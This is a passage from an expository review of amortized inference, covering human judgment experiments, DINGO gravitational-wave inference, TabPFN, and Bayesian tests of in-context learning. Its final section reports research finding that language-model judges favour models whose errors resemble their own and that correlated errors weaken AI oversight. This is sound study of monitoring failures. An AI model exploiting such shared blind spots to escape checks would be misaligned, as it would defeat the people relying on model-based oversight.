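Given X and Y, the numerator is the probability that the general and Z both defect, and the denominator is the probability that Z defects. The exact answers are 0.84 for M and 0.80 for the general. Someone who wrongly put M at 0.6 and reused that figure would get 0.73 for the general.

Half of the participants answered the simple question first, and half answered the complex one first. Each person guessed "defect" or "loyal" and rated their confidence. Gershman and Goodman converted these responses to probabilities, which closely followed the exact ones when averaged over people (r = 0.92). They then put each person's simple answer into the exact calculation and compared the result with that person's complex answer. The two correlated when the simple question came first (r = 0.28) but not when it came second (r = −0.11).

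A control question had the same structure as the complex one but was about a part of the hierarchy that no simpler question had covered. Because the hierarchy is symmetrical, the simple answer can still be used to calculate a prediction for the control question. These predictions did not correlate with people's answers to the control question in either order, so the result is not just due to some people giving high answers to everything.

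The effect is weak. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the complex answers, and with 73 people its 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.48. The difference between the two orders is more than two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. Even complete reuse might not produce a much higher correlation. In the example above, raising the simple answer from 0.5 to 1 moves the predicted complex answer only from 0.70 to 0.84, so small errors in setting the confidence slider could hide most of the signal. Gershman and Goodman found the same problem when they simulated a reasoner that stores and reuses sampled estimates. Reuse produced a strong correlation, but independent noise in the responses could easily hide it.

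In a second experiment, 134 other people answered the same questions as fast as they could, without rating their confidence. Gershman and Goodman analysed the 103 who gave the more likely answer to the complex question. When the simple question came first, people answered the complex question faster than the control question. They were not faster in the other order, and the difference between the orders was just significant (p < 0.05).

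This result could be due to practice rather than reuse. People who saw the simple question first answered the complex question last, two places after the control question. The others answered it third, just before the control question. If people get faster as they go along, the complex question would gain an advantage over the control question only in the first group.

### Chairs, canoes and what people store

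In a later set of experiments, reported in *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues deliberately induced an error in people's first answer. They asked participants to imagine a friend looking at a photo and mentioning one object in it, such as a table. Participants had 20 seconds to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, the probability that the photo also contained an object starting with C. Some saw only this question, while others saw it with typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object starting with C") or atypical ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe). The correct probability is the same in all three versions.

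Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, explains why the examples should matter if people think like a short MCMC run. A chain that starts at "chair", a likely companion for a table, rejects most moves to less likely objects, so it stays longer among objects starting with C and the estimate is too high. A chain that starts at "canoe" accepts almost any move, and most lead to objects with other initials, so the estimate is too low. In a long chain, the starting object would have little effect. The chain length that best fitted people's answers in an earlier experiment was about 230 steps, and it fell to about 110 when they had to remember digits at the same time.

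The second question was always in the plain form and covered a wider set, such as objects starting with C or R. In the first experiment, 78 of the 84 participants gave usable data, with these average answers:

| Examples in the first question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| None | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Atypical | 31.4 | 46.4 |

Atypical examples lowered the first answer by 18 points and the second by 10, although the second question contained no examples. Typical examples raised the first answer by 10 points but had little effect on the second. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between questions, the estimated carry-over from typical examples to the second answer was about 4 points.

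People's errors on the two questions also correlated strongly (r = 0.67), but someone who thinks that photos are full of objects would overestimate both answers. The effect of the examples is better evidence because the experimenters assigned them at random.

A low first answer might still lower the second, whatever the questions are about. To test this, the second experiment, with 80 people, included second questions that shared no letter with the first, such as "T or R" after a question about C. The correlation between errors was 0.41 when the questions shared a letter and 0.15 when they did not.

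The same experiment tried to find out what people store. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, simulated two possibilities. A person might keep all the objects that came to mind for the first question and pool them with new ones. Alternatively, the person might keep only a summary, such as "30% for C", and add a fresh estimate for R. Remembering three digits should reduce the number of objects that come to mind, which separates the two:

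- If people keep the objects, digits during the second question should increase the carry-over, because fewer new objects dilute the biased old ones.
- If people keep a summary, digits during the first question should increase it, because the summary is then more biased, and digits during the second should make no difference.

When the digits came with the first question, typical examples raised the second answer by 5.8 points and atypical ones lowered it by 6.9. When the digits came with the second question, the shifts were 5.3 and 3.2 points, and the 3.2-point shift was not statistically significant. Dasgupta and her co-authors conclude that people store summaries. The data support this only weakly, because the effect of typical examples was nearly the same in both cases, and the effect of atypical ones differed by 3.7 points with a standard error of about 3.

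People's memory for digits gave clearer evidence that reuse saves effort. When people had to remember digits while answering the second question, they remembered them more accurately if that question shared a letter with the first.

The third experiment, with 93 usable participants, kept the letter the same but changed the photo. After a question about a photo with a sink, the second photo contained either a counter, which tends to appear with the same objects, or a sidewalk, which does not. The effect of typical examples carried over to similar photos but not detectably to dissimilar ones, and the difference between the two was marginally significant (p = 0.07). Atypical examples, which had the larger carry-over in the first experiment, had none here. People may well reuse answers selectively, but this experiment was too small to establish that. It also leaves open how people would judge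 similarity. The experimenters measured it by the KL divergence between the two posteriors, which a person could compute only after working out both.

### A recognition network with limited capacity

Storing an answer helps only with questions that contain it. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people also have something like a recognition network, which learns from all the questions they meet. The theory addresses why people give too little weight to the data in some experiments and too little to the prior in others. In experiments with bags of coloured poker chips, people who drew a sample from a bag changed their minds about which bag it was by less than Bayes' rule requires. People gave too little weight to the prior when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely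 he was to be an engineer. They told one group that 70 of the 100 people he was drawn from were engineers and another group that 30 were, yet the two groups' average answers were 50% and 55%.

A single formula can describe both errors. For two hypotheses A and B,

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = α_P × log [P(A) / P(B)] + α_L × log [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. A person with α_P below 1 underweights the prior, and a person with α_L below 1 underweights the data.

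According to the theory, the network is too small to be accurate on every question, so training makes it accurate on common questions and less accurate on rare ones, as with a PFN. A network so limited that it could use only one of the two logarithms on the right would do best to use the one that varies more from question to question, because the network's squared error is roughly the average square of the one it ignores. The theory therefore predicts that people will neglect whichever is usually less informative in the questions they meet, the prior or the data.

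To test this, Dasgupta and her co-authors recruited 201 people to play games in which a wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, someone drew a ball from it, and the participants judged which urn the ball came from. For one group, the wheel favoured an urn with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 during the first 80 trials, while the share of the main colour in each urn was only 0.5 or 0.6. The squared log odds average about 2.5 for the wheel and 0.08 for the ball, so ignoring the wheel would be about 30 times worse than ignoring the ball. For the other group, the two ranges were swapped. Both groups then played the same two test games.

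The table gives the weights fitted to the test games, for people and for 40 networks trained on the same sequences of trials.

| Informative source in training | People: prior | People: data | Networks: prior | Networks: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel (prior) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Urns (data) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

If the wheel favours the left urn by 4 to 1 and the ball favours the right urn by 4 to 1, the exact probability of the left urn is 50%. With these weights, the first group would put it at 56% and the second group at 45%, while the networks would output 69% and 36%. People moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the networks did. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people learned which part of the screen to attend to.

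The theory also reproduces older findings. Dasgupta and her co-authors trained networks with two hidden units on the problems from 15 earlier urn experiments. Like the participants, the networks underreacted to the data, more so when the sample was larger or the urns differed more. A network this small gives nearly the same answer to all problems whose exact log odds are above about 5, and likewise to all those below about −5. With eight hidden units the bias almost disappeared, so limited capacity was the cause, at least in the networks.

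Another test uses a well-known problem about a taxi in a hit-and-run accident, in a city where 85% of taxis are blue. People tend to neglect this percentage when they see only one value of it, and use it more when they answer the problem with two different values. Training a network on a single percentage doesn't teach it how the answer depends on that percentage, just as the factory's first network never learned about the prior variance. In the simulations, the network ignored the percentage completely, which is more extreme than most human results.

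### Few samples or costly precision

Limited sampling can produce biased judgments without any reuse. *The Bayesian Sampler* proposes that a person imagines N cases, counts the number S in which an event happens, and corrects for the small sample with a prior. The estimate is (S + β)/(N + 2β), where β sets the strength of the prior. With N = 10 and β = 1, an event with a true probability of 0.9 is estimated at 0.83 on average, and one with a probability of 0.1 at 0.17. This explains why people avoid extreme probabilities. In chip experiments where both bags are equally likely beforehand, the effect looks the same as giving too little weight to the data.

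The number of samples seems to vary with the task. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* reports an average fitted chain length of about 70 for judgments about causes (standard deviation 55 across people), compared with 230 steps in the photo task. One mechanism also may not explain every error. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, time pressure affected people's tendency to avoid extreme answers, which was related to their confidence. The researchers concluded that this tendency has a different source from two other errors, failing to explain away and treating independent causes as related, whereas some sampling theories attribute all three partly to the same process.

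A second rival assumes that precise beliefs are costly to hold. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, suppose that a person replaces the exact posterior P with the distribution P̂ that minimises

KL(P̂ ‖ P) − λ H(P̂)

where H is the entropy and λ is the cost of precision. The solution is proportional to P raised to the power 1/(1 + λ). For the kitchen scale that read 2 grams, λ = 1 turns N(1, 1/2) into N(1, 1). When a person estimates the bias of a coin from repeated flips, the same power applies after every flip, so old flips fade. With λ = 1 the latest flip counts as half an observation, the one before as a quarter, and so on. After a long run of heads, the estimated probability of heads is only about 2/3, and a single tail is enough to reverse the belief that the coin favours heads. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues present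 this as one possible ingredient and do not claim that it fits behaviour better than other models.

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, start from a similar idea, that people underweight their prior each time they update. If so, the order of the evidence should matter, and the researchers designed a task with urns and coloured beads to test this.

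The urn experiment with two training groups is the best evidence for distinguishing these accounts. If precision takes effort and people combine the wheel and the ball in one step, the power 1/(1 + λ) applies equally to both, so their weights should be equal. If people first form a belief from the wheel and then update it, the power applies twice to the prior, so the prior should always have the lower weight. Neither version predicts that people trained with an informative wheel give the prior more weight than the data, and neither does a fixed neglect of the prior. Using a small number of samples pulls all answers towards 50% without favouring one source of information. All three accounts would need an added rule for how experience changes the weights, which the recognition network provides.

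The photo experiments do not favour the recognition network over sampling in the same way. They suggest that people draw few samples and reuse the result, so the two ideas can be combined. Dasgupta suggests that a learned recognition network could propose the hypotheses from which sampling starts, which is a form of refinement. *Hybrid predictive coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar combination for vision. People recognise many objects within 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for repeated correction. In the model, a fast pass through a learned network makes a first guess, and slower feedback then improves it, correcting more when the guess is uncertain. The evidence comes from simulated networks, not from human experiments.

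*Hypothesis Generation and Inductive Inference in Children and Language Models* (2026) extends the sampling approach to children and agents built on language models, comparing how they work out a hidden cause by interacting with an uncertain environment. It models both with particles, a limited set of candidate explanations that gain or lose weight as evidence arrives.

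## Systems in use

Researchers and companies now run amortized networks on real data, which no simulator reproduces exactly. Gravitational-wave astronomy is the most thoroughly checked example, because astronomers have a formula for the likelihood and can use it to test each new result.

### Merging stars and black holes

When two black holes or neutron stars spiral together and merge, they send out gravitational waves, which slightly stretch and squeeze space. The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan record these waves along with a great deal of noise, and astronomers use the recordings to infer the masses, spins, distance and sky position of the source. Conventional samplers need days to weeks per event, according to *Eccentricity constraints disfavor single-single capture in nuclear star clusters* (2026). The number of events is also growing. In *Low-latency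 gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (2026), Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues count 289 confident mergers in the first two parts of the fourth observing run.

DINGO (deep inference for gravitational-wave observations) is a family of networks for this task, trained by neural posterior estimation. Each network receives the detector signal at many frequencies and an estimate of the noise level at each frequency. A normalizing flow then outputs the posterior. The early networks became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds, and the signal from two neutron stars lasts for minutes. Dax, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning*, published in *Nature*, shorten the input by removing the part of the signal that physics predicts. As the stars approach each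 other, the phase of the wave at frequency f is approximately

φ(f; M) = (3/128) × (πGMf/c³)^(−5/3)

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and M is the chirp mass, a particular combination of the two stars' masses. For a chirp mass of 1.2 solar masses, φ at 20 hertz is about 12,200 radians, or more than 1,900 full turns. Multiplying the data by e^(iφ), with a rough value for M, cancels most of these turns. If the value is off by 0.005 solar masses, about 13 turns remain. The software can then average neighbouring frequencies, and the input shrinks by a factor of about 100.

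The rough value of M differs between events, so the network takes it as an input. Dax and colleagues train one network on many narrow priors, each covering 0.005 solar masses on either side of a reference value. The factory's larger network, which takes the prior variance as a second input, works the same way. For a new event, the software tries 241 reference values with ten draws each and keeps the value that fits best (Dax, Green and colleagues, *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning*, 2024, the preprint of the *Nature* paper). The search takes less than a second.

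| Method | Data used | Time for a neutron-star merger |
|---|---|---|
| BAYESTAR | Signal strength over time | Seconds, for the location only |
| Fastest conventional full analysis | Complete signal | 6 minutes for the location, 2 hours for everything |
| DINGO network | Complete signal | 1 second for all 17 parameters |

Speed matters because telescopes must find the glow of a merger before it fades. In 2017, astronomers took 11 hours to find the glow from GW170817, the first neutron-star merger detected. On simulated mergers, the DINGO network's 90% sky region was typically about 30% smaller than BAYESTAR's. The improvement comes from using the complete signal, so any full Bayesian analysis should achieve it. Sharma Chaudhary and colleagues still name BAYESTAR as the source of the sky maps in public merger alerts, so telescopes that rely on those alerts do not yet benefit.

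### Checking each answer

The likelihood of gravitational-wave data has a formula if the noise is Gaussian and its level at each frequency stays constant. DINGO uses this formula to apply importance sampling to its network's draws for every event. Astronomers then report the sampling efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws.

For GW170817, the efficiency was 10.8%, so 50,000 draws were equivalent to about 5,400 exact ones. The network produces that many draws in 0.37 seconds on one graphics processor, and computing the weights takes another 0.19 seconds. The conventional sampler used for the published result typically has an efficiency of about 0.1%. The average weight also estimates the evidence, p(x), which astronomers need to compare models.

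A very low efficiency suggests that the network's posterior may be unreliable. *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025) describes applying a network trained on ordinary signals to a signal distorted by the gravity of an object along its path. The paper reports an efficiency of about 0.0001%, which left one effective draw. Neither the network's posterior nor the corrected one agreed with the result from Bilby, a standard package for conventional sampling.

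Loud signals can also cause failures, because they give narrow posteriors that are hard for a network to match. *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026) tested DINGO on simulated signals for a planned space detector. DINGO agreed closely with a conventional sampler on quieter sources. In the hardest case, the efficiency was 0.05%, meaning that a thousand effective draws would take two million draws from the network, and random fluctuations dominated the corrected posterior.

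The efficiency can be high even when the answer is wrong, because the weights compare the network only with the stated model. Suppose the noise variance in the inspector's measurements rises from 1 to 4. For a reading of 2 grams, the correct posterior is N(0.4, 0.8), but the old network still gives N(1, 1/2). If the inspector puts the new variance into the likelihood, the weights correct the answer with an efficiency of 13%. If the inspector doesn't notice the change and uses the old variance, every weight is equal and the efficiency is 100%, but the estimated offset is 0.6 grams too high.

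GW170817 may be a real case of this. Its signal overlapped with a glitch, a short burst of noise in one detector. Using only data up to ten seconds before the merger, the network had an efficiency of 78.9%, but the source's true position lay in the tail of the network's distribution. Dax and colleagues suggest the glitch could explain this, although it could also be chance. They knew the true position only because telescopes had found the source. For almost all mergers, nobody learns the true parameters. Researchers can therefore use real events to check that a network agrees with conventional samplers under shared assumptions, but can rarely use them to check whether those assumptions are right.

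### When detector noise changes

Ground movement, temperature and changes in the instrument's controls shift the detector noise over minutes to hours, as *Large Language Models for Limited Noisy Data* (2025) explains. Retraining for every change would take too long, so DINGO's developers train on a wide range of noise levels and give the network the current one as an input. This makes the task harder. In simulations based on GW170817, the average efficiency fell from 57% to 25% when Dax and colleagues trained one network for the noise levels of a whole observing run. Such a network needs about 2.3 times as many draws for the same effective sample size, but this matters little because 50,000 draws take half a second.

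Gravitational-wave detectors go offline, and astronomers sometimes discard frequencies with too much noise. Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, split the signal into short segments and randomly drop some of them during training, so the network learns to work with whatever remains. A single network analysed 48 real black-hole mergers with 17 combinations of detectors and frequency ranges. Their full set of studies would otherwise have required 94 networks.

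Training took 9.5 days on eight graphics processors. Analyzing each event takes up to about ten minutes, most of it spent on importance sampling. If a conventional sampler took one day per event, the network would take less total time, including training, for ten or more events, although the two methods use different hardware.

The median efficiency on the real events was 4.2%, compared with 1.4% for an earlier type of network on the 30 events it could handle. The median rose to 5.2% when events whose signal or noise probably did not fit the model were left out, a kind of mismatch that simulated events can't reveal.

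Another approach is to train on recorded noise. *Likelihood-free inference for gravitational-wave data analysis and public alerts* (Marx, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a network called AMPLFI that does this. Its first version used less than a day of detector data and a single noise estimate, so changes in the noise could have made it inaccurate in routine use. The new version uses about two months of recordings and estimates the noise from the 64 seconds before each training example. On 1,233 simulated mergers added to real detector data, its sky maps were about as good as BAYESTAR's. Recorded noise includes irregularities that the Gaussian formula leaves out, but nobody has a likelihood formula for such noise, so importance sampling cannot check the network against the posterior it was trained to match.

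Researchers combine the methods. The 2026 eccentricity study used DINGO for most events; drawing samples took minutes and importance sampling took hours. It used Bilby for events whose posterior reached the edge of the prior and for those that would have needed another trained network. For some events with glitches, the researchers drew 100 possible versions of the glitch, subtracted each from the data and combined the resulting posteriors. This would rarely be practical if each analysis took days or weeks.

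### Predicting missing values in tables

TabPFN predicts an unknown column of a table, such as whether a customer will repay a loan, from rows where the answer is known. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues tested it on tables of up to 10,000 rows in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). On classification tasks, it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning.

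Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has since raised the limits on table size.

| Version | Released | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The row limit for version 2.5 comes from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), but the company's *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives 100,000 for that version.

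The 2026 report compares methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, using Elo ratings calculated from head-to-head results. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss.

| Method | Elo | Fitting time (s) | Prediction time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 2.0 | 1.47 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
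| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned | 1474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, decision trees, tuned | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, decision trees, default settings | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which does extra computation for each table, won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional model and 57% of those with TabFM+, its closest rival among pretrained networks. TabPFN is more accurate and far faster than tuned models. Its advantage over CatBoost is smaller because CatBoost predicts new rows about 20 times faster. For a bank that checks millions of transactions against one fixed table, the extra time would add up with every row. To reduce it, TabPFN can process the known rows once and store the result for later predictions, which amortizes the computation within a single table.

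### Synthetic training and real tables

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* states that the model was trained entirely on synthetic tables. Prior Labs trained one of the two forms of version 2.5 further on real datasets. Synthetic tables can leave out patterns common in real ones. BeyondArena, a harder benchmark, includes test rows from a later period than the known rows, or from a group, such as a hospital, that does not appear among them. Earlier networks of this type performed worse than tuned conventional models on such data.

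TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall, but tuned neural networks are still better on grouped data, on data split by time and on large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competitors on grouped and time-split data. Many of the time-split tables are large, so it's hard to tell whether the time split or the size causes the difficulty.

After weak results on benchmarks of real tables, Prior Labs changed the synthetic prior to include more tables with many columns, with categorical columns that have many distinct values, and with test rows from groups absent from the training rows. Real data therefore influences which tables the developers simulate, even when the network never trains on it. This makes later gains on the same benchmarks weaker evidence that the network handles unfamiliar kinds of table well.

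Accurate predictions can still come with wrong uncertainty. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the prediction regions of TabPFN and TabICL could be too narrow or too wide. They name the mismatch between synthetic and real data as one cause and approximation error as another. Their remedy is conformal prediction, which uses known outcomes:

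1. Set aside some rows with known outcomes and give the network the rest.
2. For each row set aside, find the smallest of the network's regions that contains the true outcome, and record its stated probability.
3. With 99 such rows and a target of 90%, take the 90th smallest of these probabilities as the level for all new regions.

In one simulated example, the network's 95% regions were too narrow, so the level had to rise to about 96.8% to cover 95% of outcomes. The method guarantees coverage only on average, and only if new rows come from the same source as those set aside. New rows from a hospital not in the data would not meet the second condition.

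Users of TabPFN, unlike astronomers, can often check their predictions against the true outcomes later. A bank, for example, eventually learns which borrowers repaid. However, the bank cannot tell whether an error comes from an unsuitable prior or a poor approximation to the posterior, because TabPFN's usual prior has no tractable likelihood.

Good predictions also do not show what would happen if someone intervened. Stith and colleagues give the example that European regions with more storks have higher birth rates. A model could predict birth rates well from the number of storks, but importing storks would not raise birth rates.

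### Strict and loose amortization in language models

In the strict sense, amortized inference requires a stated posterior that the model is trained to match. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a language model this way in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. The term is sometimes used more loosely for any quick answer from a language model.

One task is to fill in a missing sentence in a story. Suppose a story begins "Ann packed an umbrella" and ends "She arrived soaked". A language model writes from left to right, so it normally generates the middle sentence without taking the ending into account. Say it gives "The sun shone all day" a probability of 0.3 and "She left it on the bus" a probability of 0.05, which makes the first six times as likely. The ending has a probability of 0.01 after the first sentence and 0.4 after the second, so the products are 0.003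 and 0.02. If these were the only options, the second sentence would have a posterior probability of 87%.

Hu and colleagues trained a language model with a GFlowNet objective to fill in missing sentences, sampling each in proportion to the probability that the original model gives the completed text. They also used the method to sample the reasoning steps between a question and its answer. On arithmetic problems longer than those in training, it did better than supervised training and a standard reinforcement-learning method. The target is the language model's own posterior, so even perfect samples will repeat the model's mistakes.

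In the loose sense, a model amortizes when it learns to answer immediately a question that would otherwise need long reasoning. This moves computation from use to training, but no target distribution is specified, so researchers can judge only the answers. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff for programs that play Hex. With ten times as much training compute, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search. If the original training uses T units of compute and the search for one move uses c, the extra training uses 9T and saves 14c/15 per move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 T/c moves.

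Reasoning at the time of use does the opposite of amortization, adding computation for each question much as refinement does. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking takes about 50% longer than TabPFN-3.5 per 1,000 rows and gains 44 Elo points. It is better to do the computation during training for questions that many people ask, but reasoning may be better for rare ones.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. A PFN does this by design and has a stated prior. A language model learns from ordinary text, so whether its predictions follow Bayes' rule is an open empirical question. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

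Their test uses the martingale property. A Bayesian forecast of data whose order does not matter stays the same, on average, when it is updated on outcomes drawn from the forecast itself. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 2/3. If that flip is heads, the probability of heads on the following flip rises to 9/13. If it is tails, the probability falls to 8/13. The average, 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, is again 2/3.

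Falck and colleagues had language models continue sequences of data and checked whether their predictions drifted. They also checked whether uncertainty shrank with more data, as it should. Both checks are needed because a forecaster who always moves a prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome never drifts on average, but also never becomes more certain. The models failed both checks, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

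Later papers defend a weaker claim. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a biased prior but update roughly as Bayes' rule requires once they have seen enough flips. A biased prior does not explain the earlier failures, because Bayesian forecasts have the martingale property under any prior. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct explanation. Language models encode the position of each word, so their forecasts depend on the order of the data. Averaging over many orders brings the forecasts closer to Bayesian ones. TabPFN-3.5 also averages its predictions over eight rearrangements of a table by default.

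Everyday use of language models can't settle the question, because the martingale test needs data whose order carries no information, and the order of a conversation usually matters. But it does show how far one model's errors can spread and whether a second model would catch them.

### The same error from different models

The network with a slope of 0.45 repeats one error across many scales. Comparing it with a second network that makes a different error would expose this. But different models can also give the same wrong answer to a question, and then comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Measuring this requires asking several models the same questions.

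Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

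Correlated errors can make agreement between two models a much less reliable check. Suppose each model is right on 80% of questions. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among three wrong options, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If both are instead wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

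*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. It also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

The figures in *Wrong Together*, the 2026 study of simulated human users, imply that about 38% of the total error variance was shared by the different simulators and constant across countries. Neither a second simulator nor data from a second country would have exposed this part of the error.
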